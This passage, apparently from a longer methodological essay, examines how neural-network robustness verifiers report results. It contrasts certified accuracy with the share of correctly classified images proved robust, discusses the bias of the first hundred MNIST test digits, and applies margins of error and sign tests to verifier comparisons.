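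DeepZ's developers didn't mention a filter, so their description, read literally, makes the denominator 100. But the DeepPoly paper compares its own percentages for several large networks with DeepZ's, which is fair only if both have the same denominator, and ERAN applies the filter to DeepZ as well. So DeepZ's developers probably dropped misclassified images too. DeepZ proved 50% on the large CIFAR-10 network. If that network classified 60 of the 100 images correctly, 50% would mean 30 images with the filter or 50 without it.

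A paper without a filter may also count an image as robust when the network consistently gives it the same wrong label. Neurify, a verifier from 2018, does this. Researchers ran it on the first 100 MNIST images with a network that classified 98 of them correctly. At the smallest radius, Neurify counted all 100 images as robust, while the researchers' modified version, which excludes misclassified images, counted 98. The difference here is only two images, but it could be far larger on a CIFAR-10 network that gets half its images wrong.

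NNV, a verifier still in use, doesn't count misclassified images as robust. VeriVITAL's *Image Classification*, part of the tool's documentation, defines an image as robust if the correct class has the highest score for every picture in the neighbourhood. NNV labels misclassified images "not robust" or "unknown", the same labels it gives to correctly classified images that are fragile or hard to verify. A user who wants the verified share of correctly classified images therefore has to count the misclassified ones separately.

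### Converting one ratio into the other

With N images evaluated, C candidates and V proofs, multiplying and dividing certified accuracy by C connects it to the verified share:

$$\frac{V}{N} = \frac{C}{N} \times \frac{V}{C}.$$

The factor C/N is the network's ordinary accuracy on the images in question. Subtracting V/N from V/C gives the gap between the two figures:

$$\frac{V}{C} - \frac{V}{N} = \frac{V}{C} \times \left(1 - \frac{C}{N}\right).$$

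The gap between the two ratios is the verified share times the network's error rate. The verified share can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't exceed the error rate. If a network misclassifies 4% of the images, the ratios differ by at most four percentage points.

The SRI Lab publishes C and V for PRIMA on the first 1,000 images, so both ratios can be calculated from them. "Normal" in the table means training without a defence against adversarial examples. Wong and DiffAI are methods that train a network to be provably robust.

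| Network and training | ε | Correct (C) | Proved (V) | Certified accuracy (V/N) | Verified share (V/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100, normal | 0.026 | 960 | 510 | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| MNIST 9×100, normal | 0.026 | 947 | 428 | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| MNIST 6×200, normal | 0.015 | 972 | 690 | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| MNIST 9×200, normal | 0.015 | 950 | 624 | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, normal | 0.12 | 980 | 598 | 59.8% | 61.0% |
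| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 775 | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, PGD | 2/255 | 630 | 446 | 44.6% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 483 | 48.3% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, Wong | 8/255 | 289 | 249 | 24.9% | 86.2% |

On MNIST the gap ranges from about one to six points, and it is largest for ConvBig, the least accurate of the six networks. On CIFAR-10 it is at least 26 points. The ResNet has the lowest certified accuracy in the table but the highest verified share. One could truthfully call it the best or the worst of the nine networks, though the radii differ too much for either ranking to mean much.

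CIFAR-10 networks make more mistakes partly because small photographs are harder to classify than digits, and partly because of how the networks are trained. GPUPoly's developers tested two versions of ResNet18 on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The version trained with PGD classified 823 correctly, and the version trained with DiffAI only 372. Training for provable robustness often lowers accuracy, so it shrinks C in the same networks for which researchers hope to show a large V. The images that such a network still classifies correctly are probably the easier ones, which would raise the verified share further.

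### Forty-eight images out of a hundred

Removing misclassified images from the first hundred can leave few to test. In 2020 the developers of NNV compared their tool with DeepZ on one of ERAN's CIFAR-10 networks, a convolutional network with max-pooling layers. They found that the network classified only 48 of ERAN's 100 images correctly. They still tested whether it keeps the right label when an attacker brightens pixels that are already nearly white.

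At the strongest setting, DeepZ proved 44 of the 48 candidates robust and NNV proved 46. The difference of two images is 4.2 percentage points in the verified share (91.7% against 95.8%), which is taken over the 48 candidates, and two points in certified accuracy (44% against 46%), which is taken over all 100 images. The smaller denominator also makes the verified share a rougher estimate for the full test set.

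NNV's developers printed "44/48" and "46/48" in their table, giving both the number of images proved and the number tried. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also gave both counts. They proved 49 of 50 CIFAR-10 candidates, which is a verified share of 98% and a certified accuracy of 49% over all 100 test images.

When a paper prints only percentages, the decimals sometimes reveal the denominator. No count out of 100 gives 91.7%, so that figure must come from a different number of images. The DeepPoly paper rounds to whole percentages, so its figures can't be checked this way.

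### When the choice changes a ranking

C, the number of correctly classified images, is the same for two verifiers run on the same network and images. The verifier that proves more images robust therefore has the higher percentage whether or not misclassified images are removed. Removing them only multiplies the gap between the two percentages by N/C, so NNV's lead over DeepZ roughly doubles when only 48 of the 100 images count.

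Removing misclassified images can, however, change which verifier ranks higher when results are averaged over several networks. Suppose that network 1 classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and network 2 only 30. Verifier X proves robustness for 60 images on network 1 and 20 on network 2, and verifier Y for 56 and 23. X has the higher average certified accuracy, 40% against 39.5%. But Y proves a higher average share of the correctly classified images, 69.4% against 66.7%, because each image on network 2 counts three times as much as one on network 1. The ranking can change only when neither verifier wins on every network.

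Comparisons between networks are much more exposed. Here is another invented example, with 100 images and one verifier:

| | Correct (C) | Proved (V) | Certified accuracy | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60 | 45 | 45% | 75% |
| Network B | 80 | 52 | 52% | 65% |

B is right and provably robust on more images, yet A has the higher share. In general, B leads in certified accuracy and A leads in verified share whenever

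$$1 < \frac{V_B}{V_A} < \frac{C_B}{C_A}.$$

In the example, 52/45 is about 1.16 and 80/60 is about 1.33, so the order flips. The condition is easiest to meet when one network is much more accurate than the other.

The two percentages can rank real networks differently too. GPUPoly's developers verified two CIFAR-10 networks trained with DiffAI, ResNet18 and SkipNet18, on the first 1,000 images at ε = 8/255. ResNet18 had 372 candidates and 268 proofs, and SkipNet18 had 321 and 260. ResNet18 is slightly ahead in certified accuracy (26.8% against 26.0%), but SkipNet18 is well ahead in verified share (81.0% against 72.0%). A reader who saw only the shares would think SkipNet18 was clearly more robust, even though the two networks are correct and provably robust on almost the same number of images.

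The problem is most serious for comparisons of training methods. Singh and colleagues tested three versions of a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network and concluded that the one trained with DiffAI was the most provably robust. That conclusion rests on percentages of candidates, and DiffAI tends to reduce the number of candidates. The ranking may well hold for certified accuracy too, but we can't tell from the percentages without the three values of C.

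### Should misclassified images count?

The usual argument for removing misclassified images is that robustness around a wrong label is undesirable. If a network classifies a 7 as a 1, a robustness proof shows only that it will keep making that mistake when the image changes slightly. Neurify counted such proofs as successes, which makes a network look better for being consistently wrong. Removing these images first also saves the time the verifier would spend on them.

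Misclassified images don't belong in V, and both ratios already leave them out of it. The argument doesn't show that they should also be removed from the denominator. An evaluation can skip them to save time and still divide by N.

The right denominator depends on what the paper is about. If the paper presents a new verifier, it makes sense to divide by C, the number of correctly classified images. No verifier could prove the misclassified images robust, so dividing by N, the total number of images, would cap every score at the network's accuracy and penalise verifiers for the network's mistakes.

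If the percentage is meant to describe the network, dividing by C can be badly misleading. For example, no perturbation can change the output of a classifier that answers "cat" every time, so even a crude verifier proves every candidate robust at any ε, and the verified share is 100%. Since cats make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, the classifier's certified accuracy on the full set is 10%. The Wong-trained ResNet is a far better classifier, but dividing by C raises its 86.2% figure in the same way.

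A percentage taken only over correctly classified images is also hard to act on in practice, because nobody knows which new images the network will classify correctly. Certified accuracy is more useful because it measures how often the network is both right and provably stable. Papers that compare training methods commonly report it next to ordinary accuracy. If both figures refer to the same images, dividing certified accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the verified share of correctly classified images.

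### Removing images that an attack breaks

Some evaluations, such as the one in *FocusBranch*, also remove candidates for which an attack finds an adversarial example. No sound verifier can prove those images robust. The number of images left is the *attack upper bound*, U. For a sound verifier, V ≤ U ≤ C, so a third ratio, V/U, is at least as high as the other two.

This filter can save a lot of time. For the normally trained MNIST ConvSmall, the SRI Lab lists 980 candidates and an upper bound of 746. Filtering would therefore remove 234 images, almost a quarter of the candidates, that the verifier could not have proved robust.

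V/U comes closer than V/C to measuring the verifier alone, because it excludes images on which an attack succeeded, which are failures of the network. The images in U without a proof are undecided. On the MNIST 6×100 network, PRIMA's 510 proofs cover 53.1% of the candidates and 60.6% of the 842 images in the upper bound. For the ResNet, U is 253, so the 249 proofs are 98.4% of the most any verifier could prove, and only four images are undecided.

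V/U is a worse measure than V/C for comparing networks. The two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the table above have the same radius and almost the same number of candidates, 630 and 631. PRIMA proved more images robust on ConvBig than on ConvSmall, so ConvBig has the higher certified accuracy and verified share. The attack also broke far fewer images on ConvBig, so its upper bound is 613, against 482 for ConvSmall. Yet its V/U is only 78.8%, against 92.5%, because it has more images that neither the attack nor PRIMA could decide. ConvBig is a much larger network, which makes tight bounds harder to compute.

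V/U also depends on the quality of the attack. A better attack finds more adversarial examples, which lowers U and raises the ratio even though the verifier has proved nothing new. Another version of the PRIMA results gives the ResNet 290 candidates instead of 289 and an upper bound of 290, so no candidate had been ruled out. With the same 249 proofs, V/U is 85.9% instead of 98.4%. The SRI Lab doesn't explain in the ERAN documentation how it obtained its upper bounds, so a reader can't tell how thoroughly the lab searched for adversarial examples. Authors who remove attacked images need to report the attack, its settings and the number of images it removed.

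### Samples made up only of candidates

Authors can also filter the images before sampling, for instance by taking the first 100 correctly classified ones. C then equals N, so the two ratios are equal. The result is the verified share of candidates, though it looks like certified accuracy.

For example, PRIMA proves robustness for 50 of the 100 random images borrowed from the Beta-CROWN evaluation. It would be wrong to compare this 50% with the 44.6% certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall. The comparable figure for ConvSmall is 70.8%, though the networks and images still differ. Converting the 50% into certified accuracy requires the network's accuracy on an unfiltered sample, which the SRI Lab's table doesn't give.

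A sample of 100 correctly classified images gives a finer percentage, because each image counts for one percentage point. The first hundred images left NNV's developers with 48 candidates, each counting for about two points. For their own MNIST experiments, they chose 100 images that their networks classified correctly. Those three networks were 98% to 99.9% accurate, so the selection can't have changed much.

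On CIFAR-10, removing misclassified images can leave networks that make different mistakes with different samples. Keeping only the images that every network classifies correctly restores a common set, but for two networks with accuracies of 60% and 80%, that leaves between 40% and 60% of the test set. It also discards every image that only the better network gets right, so the comparison no longer reflects that network's higher accuracy, as certified accuracy would.

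## Are the first hundred images typical of the test set?

Even when a paper gives both C and V for the first hundred images, the result may not hold for the other 9,900, depending on which images come first. High-school students wrote the digits in the first half of the MNIST test set, and Census Bureau employees wrote those in the second half, which are easier to recognise. The first hundred are therefore all students' digits, and a result on them is probably somewhat lower than on the full test set. CIFAR-10 has no known division of this kind.

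### Who wrote the MNIST test digits?

MNIST was made from an older collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, explains that NIST meant digits from Census Bureau employees for training and digits from high-school students for testing. The employees' digits are much cleaner, so if a program learned from them and then did badly on the students' digits, it might have learned poorly, or the students' digits might just be harder. To remove this ambiguity, LeCun and colleagues built new training and test sets, each with about half its digits from each group.

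*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) describes a 1992 evaluation in which the students' digits proved significantly more difficult than the employees' for 46 classifiers from 26 organisations. Handwriting may not be the only reason, because NIST also used different methods to cut the individual digits out of the two groups' forms. Some of the difficulty may also have come from testing classifiers on a group whose digits they hadn't been trained on. This last explanation doesn't apply to networks trained on MNIST, because its training set includes digits from both groups.

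Everyone agrees that the employees' digits are easier, but not on which group comes first in the test file. A study that traced every digit back to its writer found that the employees' digits come second. LeCun and colleagues had earlier written that the first 5,000 test images come from NIST's training set, which would make them the employees' digits, and that they are "cleaner and easier than the last 5000". If this were right, the first hundred images would be easy and would make networks look more robust than they are.

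### How the tracing worked

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, set out to rebuild MNIST from the NIST originals. The originals are 128 × 128 pixels in pure black and white, while MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels in shades of grey. In the published description of the conversion, each digit is shrunk to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and then centred by its centre of mass. The description omits details such as how to crop the original and how to round the position of the centre. Yadav and Bottou's first attempt therefore produced digits that looked like MNIST but couldn't be matched reliably to individual MNIST images, because many people write a 1 or a 0 in much the same way.

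Yadav and Bottou began with a few digits that were easy to identify. For example, the lightest zero in the MNIST training set turned out to be the lightest zero in their rebuilt set. They adjusted the centring and shrinking steps until the grey pixels along the edges of such digits agreed. Once the rebuilt images were close enough to compare in bulk, they measured the distances between rebuilt digits and MNIST digits, and used a standard algorithm to pair up the two sets so that the total distance was as small as possible. The pairs that matched worst showed where the cropping was still wrong, and they corrected it before matching again. They went through five versions this way. At one point their set had an extra zero, which turned out to be a duplicate that the creators of MNIST had noticed and removed.

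The final matches are very close. For half of the training digits, the distance between the rebuilt image and the MNIST image is at most 8.7, roughly the same as if 76 of the 784 pixels were each off by one grey level. No pixel in any training digit is off by more than three of the 255 levels, though for 147 of the 60,000 digits this is true only after shifting the image by one pixel. Two different people's sevens would differ far more. Since NIST recorded who wrote each digit, a match also identifies the writer.

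Yadav and Bottou tuned their method for rebuilding the images on training images only, so the test images provided an independent check. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network they trained on MNIST, misclassified 0.82% of the original test images and 0.81% of the rebuilt ones.

Yadav and Bottou found that the first 5,001 test images seem to be a random selection from the digits of 250 high-school students. The other 4,999 are NIST images 35,000 to 39,998 in their original order, written by 48 Census employees. Yadav and Bottou call these images "comparatively very clean" and say they contribute little to the total test error.

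### Why the tracing outweighs the dataset's own page

LeCun and colleagues state the order of the test file in one sentence, without evidence. Yadav and Bottou found a match for every image and published their code and data, so anyone can look up who wrote the first hundred digits.

The tracing also matches a detail that LeCun and colleagues give on the same page where they put the employees' digits first. They write that they filled up the test set with employees' digits starting at number 35,000 of the NIST training set. Yadav and Bottou found an unbroken run of 4,999 images that begins at exactly this number, a result that faulty matching could not plausibly have produced.

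The page's description of how LeCun and colleagues built the test set also fits this order. They put in the digits of 250 students and then completed the set with employees' digits. This suggests that the students came first and that the sentence about the file order reverses the halves. It isn't proof, because they may have rearranged the images afterwards, and in most of the training file, images from the two groups alternate.

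The page has other, similar errors. LeCun and colleagues give the number of students' digits in the NIST collection as 58,527, but Yadav and Bottou counted 58,646 and also found that the page uses the wrong names for the two NIST databases. They were well placed to check the page. Bottou had worked on the first published comparison of classifiers on MNIST in 1994, and the pair thank all three creators of the dataset for information about its origins.

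Yadav's master's thesis, also titled *Cold Case* (2019), gives the same division of the test set, but it describes the same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### What this means for the first hundred digits

The students' digits are in random order, so the first hundred MNIST images are close to a random sample of the first half of the test set, but not of the whole set. The 250 students contributed about 20 digits each to the file. A random hundred of those digits would come from about 80 people, so one student's odd handwriting can't affect the result much.

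If the census employees had come first, the first hundred images would have been a much worse sample. Their half has about 104 digits per person, and the NIST training set keeps each person's digits together, so papers would have tested networks on the handwriting of only one or two people.

The effect of using only students' digits is easy to write down. Let $s$ be the share of students' digits that are correctly classified and proved robust, and $c$ the same share for the employees' digits. The two halves are practically equal in size, so certified accuracy on the full test set is the average of $s$ and $c$. A slice from the front of the file estimates $s$ alone, and its bias is

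$$s - \frac{s+c}{2} = \frac{s-c}{2}.$$

If the verifier proves robustness for 70% of the students' digits and 80% of the employees', the result on the full test set would be 75%. The slice would be too low by five points on average, which is half the difference between the groups.

$s$ is probably smaller than $c$. An untidy 4 that already looks a little like a 9 probably needs a smaller change before the network classifies it as a 9, so a verifier is less likely to prove it robust at a given ε. But this is a prediction, because Yadav and Bottou studied ordinary classification errors, not robustness proofs.

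The bias should also disappear when ε is tiny or huge, since a verifier may prove nearly every image robust in both halves at a tiny ε and proves none in either half at a huge one. The halves can differ substantially only at radii where some proofs succeed and others fail. Papers usually choose these radii because they show differences between verifiers.

### The order of the CIFAR-10 test file

Krizhevsky says that the 1,000 test images from each CIFAR-10 class were randomly selected and that the training images are in random order, but he doesn't give the order of the test images. If the test file were sorted by class, the first hundred images would all come from one class, such as airplanes.

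The file includes each image's label, so it is easy to check whether the images are sorted by class. Published accuracy figures also make a sorted file very unlikely. Müller and colleagues, who built GPUPoly, list how many images three CIFAR-10 networks classify correctly among the first 500 and among all 10,000. The percentages are 56.4% and 56.1% for the first network, 45.2% and 46.0% for the second, and 46.4% and 46.2% for the third. Networks are usually much less accurate on some classes than on others, so 500 images from one class would be very unlikely to match the ten-class average this closely for all three networks.

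It is therefore reasonable to treat the first hundred CIFAR-10 images as roughly a random sample of the test set, although they don't have its exact balance of classes. A random hundred contains ten images of each class on average, but five or fifteen cats would not be unusual. If a network is especially fragile on cats, the number of cats affects the percentage, but the formula for sampling error already accounts for this.

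### How far off can a hundred images be by chance?

Suppose that a verifier would prove a share $p$ of a large set of images, and that someone runs it on $n$ images drawn at random. The result will typically miss $p$ by about one *standard error*:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In about 95% of such samples, the result lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, a distance usually called the 95% margin. Yadav and Bottou use the same formula for error rates, rounding 1.96 to 2. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the margin is 9.8 percentage points. The table gives the margin in percentage points for other cases.

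| Images in the denominator | Result near 50% | Result near 75% | Result near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The first row applies to cases like the CIFAR-10 network that classified only 48 of the first hundred images correctly. If the percentage is a share of candidates, $n$ is the number of candidates, not the number of images in the slice, so dropping misclassified images widens the margin of error.

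Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many images. Going from 100 images to 1,000 takes ten times as much computing and makes the margin about a third as wide.

These margins are large compared with the differences readers may want to interpret. ETH Zurich lists 43% for DeepPoly on the ConvBig MNIST network at ε = 0.3. That figure comes from at most a hundred images, so its margin is about ten points, and the share for students' digits in general could easily be 35% or 50%. Comparing two verifiers on the same images is more precise, because a batch of hard images lowers both results.

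The formula is an approximation and is poor near 0% or 100%. For 97 proofs out of 100, it gives a margin of 3.3 points, which would allow a share above 100%. An exact calculation gives a range from about 91.5% to 99.4%. Even if a verifier proves all hundred images robust, the share in the whole population could be as low as about 96%.

It also assumes that the images are independent. This is nearly true of the first hundred MNIST digits, which about 80 people wrote, but less true of the full test set, where 48 people wrote 4,999 of the 10,000 images. Those 4,999 images provide less information about how a network would do on new people's handwriting than 4,999 digits each written by a different person.

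### The same networks on 500 and on 10,000 images

Müller and colleagues' results make it possible to test whether slices of MNIST really give figures that are too low. For six networks, they report GPUPoly's proofs on both the full test set and the first 500 images, with the same values of ε, so only the images differ.

The table gives certified accuracy. The last column divides the difference by the standard error for a random sample of 500.

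| Network and training | ε | First 500 images | All 10,000 images | Difference (points) | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500, normal | 8/255 | 334 (66.8%) | 7,291 (72.9%) | −6.1 | 3.1 |
| MNIST ConvSuper, normal | 8/255 | 428 (85.6%) | 8,885 (88.9%) | −3.3 | 2.3 |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.3 | 441 (88.2%) | 8,809 (88.1%) | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 6×500, normal | 1/500 | 219 (43.8%) | 4,519 (45.2%) | −1.4 | 0.6 |
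| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 8/255 | 127 (25.4%) | 2,650 (26.5%) | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, DiffAI | 8/255 | 138 (27.6%) | 2,838 (28.4%) | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The two normally trained MNIST networks do worse on the first 500 images, as expected from the origin of the digits. On the 6×500 network, the first 500 images gave 334 proofs, about 31 fewer than a random 500 would have given.

The DiffAI-trained MNIST network, ConvBig, shows no difference. On CIFAR-10, all three results are slightly lower on the slice, but each difference is smaller than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The fact that all three are lower adds little evidence, because all three come from the same 500 photographs.

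Removing misclassified images doesn't explain the MNIST differences. The verified share of candidates on the 6×500 network is 67.7% for the first 500 images and 74.1% for the full set, a gap of 6.3 points instead of 6.1. For ConvSuper, the gap is 3.3 points either way. On CIFAR-10, dividing by the smaller number of candidates widens the gaps to between 1.4 and 2.9 points, but it also widens the margins.

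### Could the MNIST gaps be luck?

If the first 500 images were a random sample of the test set, a gap of 3.1 standard errors or more would occur about one time in 500. But the table contains six comparisons, and the largest of six gaps is more likely to be this big by chance than a single gap is. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Yadav and Bottou also discuss and which multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons. This gives at most about one in 80 for the 6×500 network, which is still fairly strong evidence. For ConvSuper, the probability rises from about one in 50 to about one in eight, so its gap alone is weak evidence.

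The correction is valid even though the networks share images, but the sharing makes the two gaps closer to one piece of evidence than to two. If the first 500 digits happen to include thirty unusually messy ones, both normally trained networks will probably struggle with them.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't fit the prediction as well. If the students' digits are harder, the networks should make more mistakes on them, but they don't. The 6×500 network classifies 98.6% of the first 500 digits correctly and 98.4% of all 10,000. ConvSuper gets 99.0% in both cases, and ConvBig gets 97.4% and 97.0%.

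The three networks misclassify 7, 5 and 13 of the first 500 images. If errors were spread evenly over the file, the expected counts would be about 8, 5 and 15. If they were all in the students' half, the expected counts would be about 16, 10 and 30. The actual counts are close to an even spread. The rarity of errors could only partly explain this, because chance would very rarely produce 13 errors for ConvBig if 30 were expected. So the first 500 images may be easier to classify than students' digits in general, or these networks' errors may be less concentrated in the students' half than Yadav and Bottou's remark about the clean images suggests.

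The first hundred images could still differ from the rest in a way that affects robustness proofs but not accuracy. On the full test set, the 6×500 network misclassifies 156 images, but 2,709 images, including those 156, have no proof. A network might label a slightly untidy digit correctly, but with too little margin for a proof. This is plausible, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it, or to tell whether the network is more fragile on these digits or GPUPoly's bounds are just looser there.

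At least two explanations are possible for ConvBig. Training with DiffAI may give the network comfortable margins on both tidy and untidy digits. Or the bias may exist but be too small to see, since 500 images would not reliably reveal a bias of two percentage points.

A direct test would compare certified accuracy on images 1 to 5,001 with certified accuracy on the rest. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on every image, so they must have had the results needed for this comparison, but they report only the totals.

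### A comparison that looks useful but isn't

Two other published results differ by 45 points, which a reader could mistake for the effect of using only the first hundred images. ETH Zurich's 43% for DeepPoly comes from the first hundred images and a DiffAI-trained ConvBig. Müller and colleagues report 88.1% for GPUPoly on the full test set, with a network of the same name, size and training method, and at the same radius. GPUPoly proves the same images robust as DeepPoly.

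ETH Zurich's 43% and GPUPoly's result must come from networks with different weights, even though the networks share a name. GPUPoly left only 59 of the first 500 images without a robustness proof. If ETH Zurich's figure were for the same network, at least 57 of those 59 images would be among the first hundred, leaving at most two among the next 400.

PRIMA's results on the first 1,000 images don't help either. ETH Zurich lists a DiffAI-trained ConvBig that classifies 929 of them correctly, but this is almost certainly a different network from Müller and colleagues' ConvBig, which classifies 487 of the first 500 correctly. If they were the same network, it would have made 13 mistakes on the first 500 images and 58 on the second 500. ConvSuper also appears in both sources, but ETH Zurich's version had DiffAI training and Müller and colleagues' had normal training.

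This leaves the six GPUPoly comparisons as the main evidence on how much the slice changes the result. Any new comparison has to use networks with the same weights, not just the same name, and the number of correctly classified images is a quick way to check.

### How large is the bias, and does a longer slice help?

For the 6×500 network, the front of the file understates certified accuracy by an estimated six points. The figure for the first 500 images has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the true bias could be anywhere from two to ten points. If certified accuracy averages 72.9% over both halves and is 66.8% on the students' digits, it would be about 79% on the employees', a gap of about 12 points. The same calculation for ConvSuper gives 85.6% for the students and about 92% for the employees.

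These estimates can't be added to other papers' results as a correction, because they come from two networks at one radius and the bias for ConvBig is close to zero. For a normally trained MNIST network at a radius where many proofs fail, a figure from the first hundred images is probably a few points too low.

With only a hundred images, sampling error matters more than this bias. If the 6×500 network's true rate on students' digits is 66.8%, the rate measured on a hundred of them has a margin of error of about nine points. That measurement would usually be compatible with the full-set figure of 72.9%, so nobody would notice the bias.

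Taking more images from the front of the file doesn't remove the bias, because the next 4,901 digits are also by students. The bias stays at six points while the margin of error shrinks, falling below the bias after about 230 images. With the first 1,000 images, the margin is about three points, so a typical result would be 66.8% plus or minus three, a range that excludes the correct figure for the full test set. The larger sample estimates the students' half more precisely, but a reader who takes it for an estimate of the whole test set will be too confident in it.

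This applies to PRIMA's results on the first 1,000 MNIST images. For example, the 51.0% for the normally trained 6×100 network is probably lower than it would be on the full test set. The size of the difference is unknown, because the network and radius differ from those Müller and colleagues used.

Taking every hundredth image instead of the first hundred would avoid most of the bias without requiring more images. It would select about 50 digits from each half of the file. In the employees' half, where each person's roughly 104 digits are grouped together, that means about one digit per writer. The rule is as easy to repeat as "the first 100". It would make little difference for CIFAR-10, since nothing suggests that the first images in that file are unusual, and taking more of them gives a better estimate.

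## Can a shared set of a hundred images still rank verifiers fairly?

The first hundred images can give a poor estimate of a network's robustness and still be useful for comparing two verifiers. If both verifiers run on the same network, ε and images, hard images lower both their percentages, so the difference changes much less than either percentage. Much of the bias from the students' handwriting on MNIST should cancel for the same reason.

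An invented example illustrates how much sharing images helps. Suppose verifier A would prove 55% of all images robust and verifier B 50%, and A proves every image that B proves. If two papers each drew their own random hundred, the standard error of the difference would be about seven percentage points, and B would come out ahead about a quarter of the time. On a shared random hundred, B could not come out ahead, and the two would tie only if the sample contained none of the images that only A proves, which would happen about once in 170 draws.

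*Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes a comparison between verifiers that weren't tested on a shared set of images. The paper introduces the Beta-CROWN verifier, which splits ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases and bounds each case quickly on a graphics processor. A competing verifier, SDP-FO, needs more than 20 hours per image, so the paper takes its percentages from an earlier paper. The new paper's own runs used 200 images, so their results are all multiples of 0.5%. SDP-FO's seven figures all fit a sample of 500, but some, including 39.6% and 47.8%, are impossible with 200 images. On a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-A-Mix, Beta-CROWN has 41.5% and SDP-FO 39.6%. The 1.9-point gap is less than half the standard error for two separate samples of those sizes, so the choice of images alone could explain it.

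The same paper also compares the two verifiers image by image on two networks. Beta-CROWN computed a tighter bound than SDP-FO on all 100 random test images.

### Counting the images on which two verifiers disagree

The difference between two verifiers' scores depends only on *discordant images*, those that one verifier proves robust and the other does not. If $a$ is the number of images that only verifier A proves and $b$ is the number that only verifier B proves, A's lead is $a - b$.

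Yadav and Bottou use this idea to compare classifiers by their mistakes on a shared test set. Applied to verifiers, their criterion is that A is better than B, with about 95% confidence, if

$$a - b \ge 1.7\,\sqrt{a + b}.$$

Whether a lead is significant depends on its size relative to the number of disagreements, not on the number of test images. Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 test images, on which one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. The ordinary margins of error overlap. But if 40 of the errors belong only to the first classifier and 10 only to the second, the lead of 30 is far above the required 12.

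This advantage also holds up much better under repeated testing. With a Bonferroni correction, the conclusion in the example would hold even if it were one of 4,545 comparisons on the same images. But after only 50 experiments, the corrected margin around the first classifier's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, too wide to distinguish it from the second classifier's error rate.

### Did classifier rankings hold on new digits?

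MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 and used them to test the old rankings. LeNet-5's error rate rose from 0.82% on the usual test set to 1.08% on the new digits, and the error rate of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, rose from 1.47% to 1.8%. The order of the classifiers stayed almost the same, and the best one on the old digits was also the best on the new ones.

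In one exception, VGG-11 had a lower error rate than ResNet-18 on the old digits, 0.37% to 0.41%, but a higher one on the new digits, 0.53% to 0.51%. LeNet-5 also changed places with another convolutional network, which it had led by 0.82% to 0.86% on the old digits. Both leads amount to four images in 10,000. Yadav and Bottou mention four extra errors as enough to call one classifier worse, but under their formula that is true only if the other classifier makes no errors that the first avoids.

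All this supports the ranking of verifiers only by analogy. Yadav and Bottou compared classifiers' mistakes, not robustness proofs, and they started with 10,000 images, not a hundred. A verifier also has a separate result for each network and ε, while a classifier has one error rate on a test set. The arithmetic of discordant images applies to both, but stable rankings have not been established for verifiers. No published study appears to have rerun a set of verifiers on fresh images to see whether their order changes.

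### How large a lead is enough?

Yadav and Bottou's formula is an approximation for large counts. With a hundred images, the discordant ones may number fewer than ten, and an exact *sign test* is safer. Suppose the two verifiers are equally good, so that each discordant image is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With $m = a + b$ discordant images, the probability that at least $a$ of them favour A is

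$$p = \frac{1}{2^m} \sum_{k=a}^{m} \binom{m}{k}.$$

If A leads by three images and B proves nothing that A misses, $p$ is 1/8, or 0.125. A lead of four gives 0.0625, and $p$ falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only when the lead reaches five. Under the approximate formula, a lead of three would already be significant.

The lead has to be larger when some images favour the other verifier:

| Images only B proves | Images only A must prove | Lead needed | p |
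|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.049 |

These one-sided tests suit a claim, made in advance, that a new verifier beats an old one. Anyone who sees the results before asking whether the leader is better should double $p$, and then a clean lead of five is not enough. For ten one-sided comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a clean lead of eight.

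Papers rarely report discordant images. They usually report only each verifier's total, which gives $a - b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. The attack upper bound U limits both, because an image that only A proves must have survived the attack and B must have failed to prove it. So $a$ is at most U minus B's total, and $b$ is at most U minus A's total. For a fixed lead, $p$ grows with the number of disagreements, so these limits give the largest possible $p$.

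### Beta-CROWN against PRIMA

The PRIMA paper compares PRIMA with Beta-CROWN on two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, using the random sets of 100 images from Beta-CROWN's evaluation. On the network CNN-B-Adv, Beta-CROWN proved 46 images and PRIMA 43. The paper describes Beta-CROWN as slightly more precise there, which is true of those hundred images, but the lead is weak evidence about other images. If PRIMA proved nothing that Beta-CROWN missed, $p$ is 0.125. If the two disagreed as often as the upper bound of 83 allows, $p$ is about 0.41. No pattern of disagreement would bring $p$ below 0.05.

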